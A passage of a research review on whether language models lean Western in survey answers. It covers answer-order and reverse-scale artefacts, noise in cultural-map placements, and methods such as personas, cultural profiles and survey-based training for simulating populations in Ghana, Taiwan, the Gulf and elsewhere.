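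The problem was reverse-coded questions, where a higher number means less of what is being measured. Suppose 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", but the prompt omits this. A model that takes 5 to mean strong agreement will give the most tolerant country the highest number and so rank it as the least tolerant, even if it has associated the right attitude with every country.

Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions, varying whether the prompt named the country and whether it labelled the ends of the scale in words. Labelling the ends stopped the reversals. To a researcher unaware of the problem, the original answers would look like machine bias, because the errors are large and their direction depends on the question. It is unclear how much this contributed to the results of Boelaert and colleagues, and larger models may infer the direction of a scale more reliably.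 Still, anyone who wants to show that a model's errors are random should rule out that the model reversed the scale.

### Answer order and near-even answers

Researchers began to doubt surveys of language models soon after the first ones were run. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year to collect facts such as people's sex, health insurance and employment. The human answers came from about 3.2 million people.

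All the models showed a bias towards the option labelled "A", whatever the answer attached to it. In one illustration, a model asked whether a person has given birth in the past year puts about 80% of its probability on "A", both when "A" means yes and when it means no. Swapping the options therefore changes the population the model seems to describe from one in which most people have just had a baby to one in which few have.

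The usual remedy, which survey researchers also use with people, is to average over all possible orders. In the illustration, this leaves a nearly even split between yes and no. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after averaging, base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, even where nearly all Americans give the same answer. Models with instruction or preference tuning varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even for the version of GPT-4 that came nearest to the human data, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

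This matters for claims about whom a model represents, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will best match the group whose members are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in American opinion polls. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models were closest in such polls to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Those were the income, political and religious groups with the most evenly spread answers. The pattern also appeared in the international questions that Durmus and colleagues had used to compare a model with national populations.

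The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the near-uniform answers it found are a poor guide to current models. Such answers also can't explain all the evidence for a Western lean. In Haslett and colleagues' comparison, models were more accepting than Chinese participants of some acts and less accepting of others, just as Americans were. A model that always answered near the middle of the scale would show this pattern only if the Chinese averages for those acts fell on opposite sides of the middle.

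How a model produces its answer can matter as much as the order of the options. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four small open models. He compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with sampling, which draws the next token at random from the likely ones. He also compared bare numerical answers with answers that followed written reasoning.

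Libovický put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the model and the human average. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran, the most distant pair he reports, are 0.069 apart. With reasoning, Mistral-7B was 0.022 from Americans when using sampling, which is within the range for two Western countries, but 0.188 from them when using greedy decoding, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

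A model can match a country's average answers without its answers fitting together as people's do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers was linked, in each human population and across repeated runs of each model. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95 on his measure of these links. Mistral-7B, in the set-up that matched American averages so well, differed from Americans by 1.62, and its answers were linked more rigidly than people's. Chance may account for part of this, since he recommends only dozens of runs per model, while the WVS interviewed at least 1,200 people in each country.

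### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind the claim that a model is aligned with a culture. The first, stability, is that the alignment survives trivial changes to the test. The second, extrapolability, is that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can make the model answer as people from a given culture do. The paper tests these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

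To test stability, the researchers used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a data set by Durmus and colleagues, with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one culture to another.

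People are also sensitive to the order of options, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how far human answers would have moved under the same changes. The comparison with 0.114 therefore doesn't establish that models are less stable than people, only that testing a model in one format is not enough to place it among countries.

A second experiment replaced direct questions with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote technology-sector cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, without changing their content. The models then rated 100 pairs of letters for each of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had the largest effects, 0.77 for long-term versus short-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence versus restraint, but the effect was only 0.02 for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. Changing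 the number of points on the rating scale had effects below 0.09 on every dimension.

The models also rated the letters differently when the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as interchangeable, which is debatable because an applicant and a manager may want different things from a letter. But an employer who uses a model to screen applicants will choose one prompt, and any cultural preference that comes with it will affect every applicant, even if another prompt would have reversed that preference.

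To test extrapolability, they had the models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, then sorted the countries into clusters. Clusters based on only one or two of the survey's six dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is a good reason to distrust short questionnaires for people as much as for models. Each model also simulated only 13 of the countries, so apparent differences between countries may be differences between models.

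The steerability test compared the models' answers with real ones from the 15 countries. When told to answer as someone from a given country, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human populations as those populations were from one another. A prompt optimised by software using examples of human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94, which means people from another country were still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model was.

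These ratios probably exaggerate the failure. GlobalOpinionQA has no answers from individuals, so the human side of the comparison must be a national summary, most likely an average. The models gave single answers with the randomness turned off. If half of a country chooses 1 and half chooses 4, the average is 2.5, which no single answer can match. Each real citizen's answer would also be 1.5 points away from that average.

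Khan and colleagues also re-examined the conclusion by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. The original study had made the model choose between saving lives in different countries. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, once on a four-point scale that forced a preference and once on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The four-point scale produced an unequal ranking, as in the original study, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time.

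The ranking thus depended on the lack of a neutral option, but it may still be meaningful. Developers train assistants to avoid favouring nationalities, and a model may choose the neutral answer for that reason while still breaking ties in a consistent direction. The five-point result is more relevant to an assistant that answers questions, but the four-point result may be more relevant to an agent that has to allocate a scarce resource, because it can't always choose "no preference".

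### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* applies similar doubts to the cultural map, on which Tao and colleagues had placed OpenAI's models. Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions behind the map to twelve models. They used 30 wordings of the instruction, ten in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and "combative", which told the model to answer directly and decisively. They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

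noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the prompt stays the same, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. For ratings of the importance of God from 1 to 10, the small model Gemma2-2B had a σ_seed of 1.62 and a σ_prompt of 1.52, while σ_culture was 1.90. The ratio is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90, or 1.65. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

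The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it. The question on abortion had the highest median ratio. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's on two, so larger models were not always steadier. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

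Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Models tend to refuse the questions on which cultures differ most, so leaving out refusals can bias a comparison. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

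They could place the other ten models. The positions below are averages over the ten neutral wordings.

| Model | Developer's country | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
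| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |

All ten models are in the self-expression half of the map. The four Chinese models average 2.80 on that axis and the other six average 3.09, while the average country is at about 0.4. On the other axis, which measures secular values, the models range from well below zero to almost 4. They all lean towards individual freedom and tolerance, but they don't all lean towards secular values, so "Western" describes only part of what they have in common.

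The noise does not explain this shared lean. Even if Mistral-7B's shift of 2.4 units had been directly towards survival values, the model would still have been at about 1.25, closer to the self-expression end than the average country. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expression. The lean also appears in the four steadier models, which have a ratio above 1 on no more than two questions. They average 3.13, slightly more than the whole group.

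The ratio can mislead partly because its denominator, σ_culture, measures how much the models differ from one another. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of homosexuality between 9 and 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two noise terms add up to 0.4 for each model. The ratio is 1.33, so the question fails the test. But in a country where the average answer is 3, every model's rating is at least six points too high, which is fifteen times the noise. A bias that all the models share lowers σ_culture and raises the ratio, so a question can fail the test even when the bias is large.

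The ratio shows whether a researcher can tell one model from another by asking once. To test whether models differ from people, one would divide the noise by the spread between countries, as Khan and colleagues did. Averaging over many wordings can also reduce the noise, but it won't remove the effect of a tone that all the wordings share.

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean comes less from training data than from how researchers have given models the survey. Their results support this only weakly, since the lean remained after every change they made to the instructions. They used only English and only ten questions, so the language or the choice of questions could still be responsible, although Haslett and colleagues found that asking in Chinese made little difference. The case against assigning models precise coordinates is much stronger, because showing that GPT-4o is closer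 to one Western country than to its neighbour would need far better measurements than most studies have made.

### Random errors with a Western average

A model's errors can look random from one question to the next and still lean Western across hundreds of questions. Suppose the error on each question is the sum of a constant lean of 0.2 towards the American answer and a random part with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error on any one question will then be in the American direction about 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected with no lean.

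With four questions, the average error has a standard error of 0.5, so a lean of 0.2 is too small to detect. Atari and colleagues used 262 variables. With that many independent questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.06, less than a third of the lean. People's answers on religion, abortion and divorce tend to be correlated, so 262 real questions carry less information than this suggests. Still, a study of four questions and a study of hundreds could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error.

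The lean may also vary by topic. Jeripity Venkata reports that the individualist bias in models' advice was strongest on marriage and gender roles, and reversed on authority at work. The reversal is less clear evidence than it could be, because the audit used confidence in the government to measure deference to authority. Haslett and colleagues' study provides better evidence, since a few topics, such as sexual morality, accounted for much of the American lean it found. The direction of a model's error may be quite predictable within such topics, even if it is not predictable across a whole survey.

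Whether the Western lean or the random error matters more depends on how the model is used. A pollster who simulates Nigerians' answers to a single question gains little from knowing that models lean Western on average. The random error in this example is five times as large as the lean, so subtracting the lean would leave most of the error. For a company whose assistant advises people on thousands of subjects, the random errors point in many directions, while the lean adds up.

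## The case that models can simulate many populations if given the right information

Some researchers accept that language models often give Western answers, but think this happens only because the prompt doesn't specify whose views to give. Because the training text contains the views of many groups, they think a model can answer as any of these groups if the prompt describes the group well enough.

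This view combines a claim about memory with a claim about inference. The memory claim is that a model has already learned how Ghanaians, for example, answer questions about religion, so the word "Ghana" is enough to elicit those answers. The inference claim is that if a researcher tells the model that someone considers God very important and distrusts strangers, the model can predict that person's other answers. A model could be good at inference and still have learned little about Ghana. Khan and colleagues found that models do poorly when asked to answer as people from a named country, which counts against the memory claim but has little bearing on the inference claim.

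### Algorithmic fidelity in American surveys

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic test of this view in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases, each matching a different human group, and that the right description could select among them. Most discussions of biased AI had treated bias as a single property of a whole model. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups.

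They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. It gave details such as the person's race, age, ideology, party and churchgoing, and GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how the person had voted. People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so the researchers took the mix of backstories from the survey:

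P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The survey provides P(backstory), the share of people with each backstory, so the model only has to estimate P(vote | backstory), the chance that a person with that backstory votes for a given candidate.

GPT-3 chose the same candidate as the real participant in 85% of cases for the 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Its averages were also fairly close to the participants'. It estimated Donald Trump's vote share at 43.2% in 2016, when 47.7% of participants reported voting for him, and at 47.2% in 2020, when 41.2% did. The errors went in opposite directions, so they don't suggest a constant political lean.

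But the backstories included each person's party, which makes an American's vote easy to guess. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three elections, but 59%, 62% and 53% for people who leaned towards neither party, which is not much better than chance. Models can also exaggerate what a party label implies. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), 99.96% of the Democrats simulated by GPT-3.5 voted for Joe Biden and 99.22% of the simulated Republicans voted for Trump, both more extreme than the figures for the real groups.

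Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. Pairs of answers were linked about as strongly in the simulated data as in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not check whether each prediction matched the person's real answer.

All of this evidence came from the United States, and Argyle and colleagues limited their conclusions to American politics. They showed that a description can get a model to simulate different groups of Americans, but their results can't show whether a description can get it to simulate Ghanaians.

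### Naming a country

The simplest way to ask a model to simulate another population is a cultural prompt, which names a country. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gives the example "you are an average human being born in China and living in China". Tao and colleagues found that naming a country reduced the cultural bias of the models they tested but did not eliminate it. Abels and colleagues found the same with Gemma-4-31B, whose answers consistently fell short of the named country's position on the cultural map. Naming a country can even make the match worse. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers moved further from those of Americans after it was told to answer as an American.

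Abels and colleagues compared twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, and found no clear effect of size on how well a model simulated answers from a named country. The simulated answers also varied far less than human ones.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much naming a country helps a model predict survey answers there. They asked seven open models how someone from a given country would answer World Values Survey (WVS) questions, and scored each model's probabilities against the real distribution of answers, with 1 as a perfect match. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. This reduced the average score only from 0.613 to 0.599 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, and from 0.749 to 0.748 for the smallest Vicuna model. The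 models were therefore giving nearly the same answers whichever country the prompt named. None had more than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models, but it is strong evidence against the memory claim for small ones.

### Cultural profiles

Researchers can also describe a culture to the model instead of relying on what it associates with the culture's name. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja did this in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* for six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Orma, Tsimané, Machiguenga, Aché and Yanomami. For each society, a program searched the web and picked out the most relevant passages from the results. Claude 3 Opus turned these into a profile that covered topics such as kinship, economic life and values. GPT-3.5 then read the profile and played economic games as a representative member of the society.

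In the Dictator Game, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether it would offer the other player various shares of a day's wage, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and repeated each question 100 times. The model agreed to give nothing in 20% of trials with a Machiguenga profile, in 3% with an Aché profile, and in none without a profile. The difference between the two profiles fits anthropologists' reports that the Aché share meat widely and the Machiguenga cooperate mainly within families.

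The Ultimatum Game results were further from human behaviour. For most of the synthetic societies, the most common offer was 60% of the money, the same as GPT-3.5's offer without a profile. People in those societies usually offer less. The agents also rejected offers often, although field researchers saw no rejections among the Aché and Tsimané. Some differences between societies were in the right direction. The Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents, and real Hadza also reject low offers unusually often.

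The Yanomami agent's behaviour as dictator is hard to interpret. It said yes to only 4 of 1,100 proposed splits, turning down those that gave away nothing, half or everything, but a real dictator has to choose a split. The researchers speculate that the agent was rejecting the game itself, because exchanges among the Yanomami create lasting obligations.

These results concern only averages. Each society had a single representative agent, so repeating a question 100 times measures variation in the model's answers rather than disagreement among the Hadza. The field findings are also well known, so GPT-3.5 may have learned them in training. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Western authors wrote most of the text on which the profiles are based.

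Two of the three researchers later tried to control the model's input more precisely. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) replaced the written profile with six national scores. The scores came from the Global Preference Survey (GPS), in which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness among 80,000 people in 76 countries.

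The researchers had language models write 658 scenarios, each with a pair of responses. In a scenario about trust, one response is trusting and the other is wary. The researchers marked the trusting response as better for countries with a trust score of zero or above, and the wary response as better for countries with a negative score. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries. The labels depend only on whether a score is negative, so the versions for Mexico and Russia, which are negative on all six scores, learned from identical labels.

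The researchers then gave each version questions from the WVS without naming the country. On trust, the versions' answers ranked the countries much as the GPS does (a rank correlation of 0.74), whereas the original model's answers, with a country name in the prompt, did not (−0.07). But the versions' agreement with real WVS answers on trust was only 0.32 (interval −0.22 to 0.77), so they may not have matched people at all. The two human surveys had a correlation of only 0.39 on trust, so a model that copied the GPS ranking perfectly would have scored no higher than that against the WVS.

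The retrained models also did worse on the full distribution of answers. On average, 49% of their simulated answers would have to change to match the human distribution, compared with 46% for the original model when its prompt named no country and 37% when it named one. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues could not confirm that all of these runs used the same set-up, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that a method can rank countries correctly on one trait while making the answers as a whole less realistic.

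### Personas built from people's values

Abels and colleagues gave the model much more specific information. They built each persona from a real WVS respondent in the target country, using the person's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The tested model then answered 35 other WVS questions as that person, and the researchers averaged its answers over many personas.

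A model given a sentence saying that someone disapproves of homosexuality may portray that person as conservative about everything. Sentences worded to discourage such generalizations gave more accurate results than sentences that only conveyed the answer.

The researchers tested the method on the United Kingdom and nine countries near the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, the method predicted average answers more accurately than a country name or a demographic description. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other methods had done worst, so the gap in accuracy between Ghana and the United Kingdom narrowed considerably. Adding the person's nationality to the persona made only a modest further difference.

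This is good evidence for the inference claim, since models can apparently work out a Ghanaian's other views from a few stated ones. It is weaker evidence that they have learned much about Ghana, because the personas already contain much of the answer. For example, they include how important God is to the person, and the test questions cover how important religion is and how often the person attends services. They also include the person's views on abortion and homosexuality, and one test question is about divorce. But the gains extended to most of the questions, so overlaps like these can't explain all of the improvement.

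Even with these personas, the simulated answers varied much less than human ones. A common remedy is to raise the model's temperature, T, which makes its less likely answers more likely. On a rating scale, however, this also moves the average. If a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 63%, 30% and 7%, and the average rises from 1.20 to 1.44. Abels and colleagues added a correction:

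q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for answer k, r_k is that answer's number on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. T spreads the answers out, and the researchers chose β so that the average returns to its original value. This brought the simulated distributions much closer to the human ones. However, they chose T for each question using people's answers to the other questions.

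Abels and colleagues do not claim that the method predicts an individual's answers, and they tested it only on the WVS. The WVS map is so well known that its associations may be unusually easy for models to use.

### Training on survey results

Researchers can also train the model on survey results instead of describing a population in the prompt. Cao and colleagues used the distributions of answers that people in 46 countries gave to 150 WVS questions. Training moved the model's probability for each answer option (A, B, C and so on) closer to the share of people who chose it. They then tested the model on other countries and other questions.

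All seven models improved with the training. Llama 3 Instruct's average score rose from 0.613 to 0.823. It did better on new countries than on new questions. For eight African countries left out of the training, it scored 0.881 on familiar questions and 0.783 on new ones. The training also helped on the Pew Research Center's international polls, where Llama chose the most common human answer on 56% of questions in one group of countries, up from 47%.

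The control with random country names shows that much of this gain has little to do with culture. The trained Llama model still scored 0.786 when the prompt named the wrong country, so more than four fifths of its improvement did not depend on naming the right one. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine tenths. Much of what the models learned was probably how people in general answer survey questions, for example that few choose "not at all important" for family.

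Part of the gain does depend on the country, though, and the country's name affected the models' answers more after training than before. Their answers still differed less between countries than people's do. The method can't be judged on individuals, because it learns and predicts only national distributions.

### Interviews and the prediction of individuals

The most detailed descriptions come from interviews. Park and colleagues gave models the results of two-hour interviews and had them answer the General Social Survey as the interviewees would. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reached a normalised accuracy of 85%.

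The 85% is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers that the models got right. People don't always give the same answers when they retake a survey, so the researchers divided the models' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model matches 68% of their answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to predict a person better than that person's own earlier answers do. But it also raises the score of a crude guess. At the same consistency, always choosing the most common answer would score 62.5% if that answer was right half of the time. The 85% therefore has to be compared with the scores of simple methods to show how much the interview contributed.

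Ku and colleagues made such a comparison in Taiwan, using information that costs less to collect than interviews. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after the 2024 elections and gave three open models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions. The models predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions. The prompts also contained the distribution of answers in the population. Ku and colleagues report a variance ratio, the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the two sets of answers are equally spread out.

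| Method | Exact matches | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 46.6% | not reported |
| Logistic regression on demographic details | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest on demographic details and the 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

A random forest is an ordinary statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. This one learned from the full answers of about 960 other people in the survey, which the language models did not see. Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached about 90% of the forest's accuracy. But always choosing the most common answer reached 80% of it. The best language model beat that guess by 5.5 percentage points and the forest beat it by 11.7, so the model achieved a little under half of the forest's improvement.

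Demographic details alone added only 0.4 points, which may help explain why the demographic personas that many studies use predict individuals' answers so poorly. A person's other answers contain far more information than their age, sex and education.

The models did best on questions closely tied to party loyalty, such as which party would most improve welfare (67%, against 66% for the forest). They did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China (23%, against 56% for the forest). Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But hedging should keep answers near the middle of the scale, and two of the three models gave answers that varied more than people's did (variance ratios of 1.24 and 1.12). The issue has no close Western equivalent, so the models may have learned too little about how it relates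 to Taiwanese people's other views.

On average, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss reproduced more of the variation in human answers than the random forest did, but were less accurate. A researcher who wants to know how divided a population is might therefore prefer them, while one who wants to predict a particular person's answer would do better with the random forest.

### Economic preferences in 74 countries

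*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* is the broadest test outside the West. It repeats the Global Preference Survey with eight language models, which took the roles of about 70,000 of the original participants in 74 countries. Each prompt gave a participant's age, sex, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill, and the interviews were in 42 languages.

The models' answers were modestly related to those of the real individuals, mostly because of demographic patterns. Men and women differed in similar ways in the simulated and human data, as did the young and the old. Controlling for age, sex and cognitive skill reduced the average coefficient linking a person's simulated and real preferences from 0.090 to 0.020. The prompt therefore gave the models little information about a person beyond what is typical for people of that age, sex and skill.

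The simulated data matched the human data less well for whole countries than for individuals. This is surprising because averaging usually removes random errors, but it can't remove an error that all the simulated people in a country share. The researchers also checked how often the two datasets showed the same differences between groups, including whether a difference was statistically clear. They agreed in 77% of cases for age, sex and cognitive skill, but in only 50% for types of culture, such as more and less traditional countries. Falk and colleagues had found that people's preferences vary more within countries than between them, so errors about culture affect the smaller part of human variation, but researchers need that part to compare countries.

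The models matched people better in economically developed countries, which supports the view that they reflect mainly Western populations, or at least rich ones. The researchers conclude that such simulations can help with early hypotheses and study design but cannot reliably replace representative surveys.

The survey they used as a benchmark has limits of its own. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, tested it on almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Answers to many of its questions were related to how people behaved when real money was at stake, but the relationship varied in strength and was not always strong. This doesn't excuse the models' errors, since their task was to reproduce survey answers, but even a perfect simulation of the survey would be an uncertain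 guide to what people do.

### Policy surveys in the Gulf

Results for the Gulf states are more favourable. In *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), GPT-4 played the role of people from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and answered questions on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. Its average answers were reasonably similar to those of real people in all three countries, but across the full set of questions they tended to correlate less well with human answers in the two Gulf states.

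GPT-4 also made its simulated people more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones. This effect was weaker for Saudis and Emiratis than for Americans, though one would expect the opposite if it came from a Western bias. A general tendency to give answers that sound informed and approving would explain this better.

*Synthetic Policymaking* tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek on existing and proposed policies in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar. The simulated answers agreed closely with people's on whether a policy was welcome and which policies were more popular. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5, but all the models' answers varied too little.

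The models also predicted support for the policies well when prompts described only the country and no personal details. This could be evidence for the memory claim, but the models may instead have relied on a ranking of policies that holds almost everywhere. Cheaper public services are probably more popular than higher fees in both Riyadh and Ohio. Testing whether answers simulated for Americans predict Saudi opinion just as well would help distinguish these explanations.

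The Gulf studies and the 74-country audit may disagree mostly because they test different things. To rank policies within a country, a model needs to know which ones people there like. The audit found models weak at comparing countries, which requires knowing how Saudis differ from everyone else.

### How much human data the methods need

The methods that give the model more information also need more human data, often from the population they are supposed to simulate.

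| What the model receives | Data from the target population | Average answers | Spread | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | None | Move towards the country but fall short | Much too narrow | Not applicable |
| Demographic description | Who lives there | Good for American votes, weaker for comparing countries | Party supporters too uniform | Weak beyond demographic patterns |
| Cultural profile | Published descriptions | Some differences in the right direction | Not modelled | Not applicable |
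| Signs of six national scores | National survey results | Follow the trust scores, but agreement with people is uncertain | Poor match to the full distribution | Not applicable |
| A person's stated values | Individual answers to the same survey | Better than other prompts in most cases | Too narrow until corrected | Not tested |
| Training on survey results | None, if other countries have answered the questions | Closer, including for new countries | Countries too similar | Not applicable |
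| A person's answers to 28 questions | Those answers and the national distributions | Not tested separately | Somewhat narrow | Slightly to moderately better than the most common answer |
| Two-hour interview | An interview with each person | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | 85% of people's own consistency |

Value personas can simulate Ghana only because interviewers had already asked Ghanaians the ten questions behind the cultural map. The method could still save money by letting researchers use an old survey to estimate how the same people would answer new questions, or to choose which questions are worth a new survey. But it cannot simulate a country where nobody has collected such answers.

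For a country whose surveys were not used in the extra training, the best evidence comes from Cao and colleagues' test on eight African countries, whose surveys were all left out. On familiar questions, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.650 before training and 0.881 after it, but the trained model still scored 0.826 when the prompt named a random country. Naming the right country therefore raised the score by 0.055 on familiar questions, and it raised the score by 0.032 on new ones. The trained models generally beat a simpler method that estimates answers from the most similar cases, so they add something beyond what could be calculated from other countries' surveys.

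All of these tests also share the weakness that the human answers existed before the researchers ran the simulation. The base models' original training data may have included published survey results, even when researchers kept a country out of any later training. A stricter test would record the simulated answers first and survey the people afterwards. González Bonorino and colleagues propose this for societies that no experimenter has visited. They already predict that the Yanomami would reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game almost as often as GPT-3.5 does without a profile. As far as they know, nobody has yet played the game with the Yanomami.

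## Whether the bias begins in the pretraining text

The usual explanation for the Western lean is that Western writers produced most of the text that models learn from. Tao and colleagues explained the positions of OpenAI's models on the cultural map this way. The explanation has four steps. Some populations are more likely than others to be online and to write there. Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, find far more text in some languages than in others. Developers' filters then discard some writers' text. Finally, a model trained to predict the next word takes on the views of the writers who remain. The evidence for the early steps is good, but the last one is hard to test.

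### From internet access to a training corpus

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (2026), gives ITU's figures as 93% online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers are online, compared with 63% of rural people, so text from poor countries probably over-represents their cities.

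Even among people who are online, most write little of the text that models learn from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the sources of early language models' training text. A relatively small number of editors had written most of Wikipedia. In OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

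English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures count websites, but models learn from pages. A main source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a foundation that copies the public web and publishes the result. In a 2026 crawl, 122 languages each made up less than 0.1% of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. The 1.7 billion in the title is rough, because the table estimates the number of speakers for only seven of those languages. The April 2026 crawl had about 2.19 billion pages, according to davanstrien's *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, so 0.1% of a crawl that size is about 2.2 million pages. Skrenta's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026)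 describes the foundation's efforts to improve its coverage of neglected languages.

A page's language is only a rough guide to its writer's culture. An English page may come from Lagos or Ohio, and its web address often doesn't show which, since Common Crawl cannot assign .com and .net sites to a region. The language statistics therefore don't show what share of the text Nigerians wrote.

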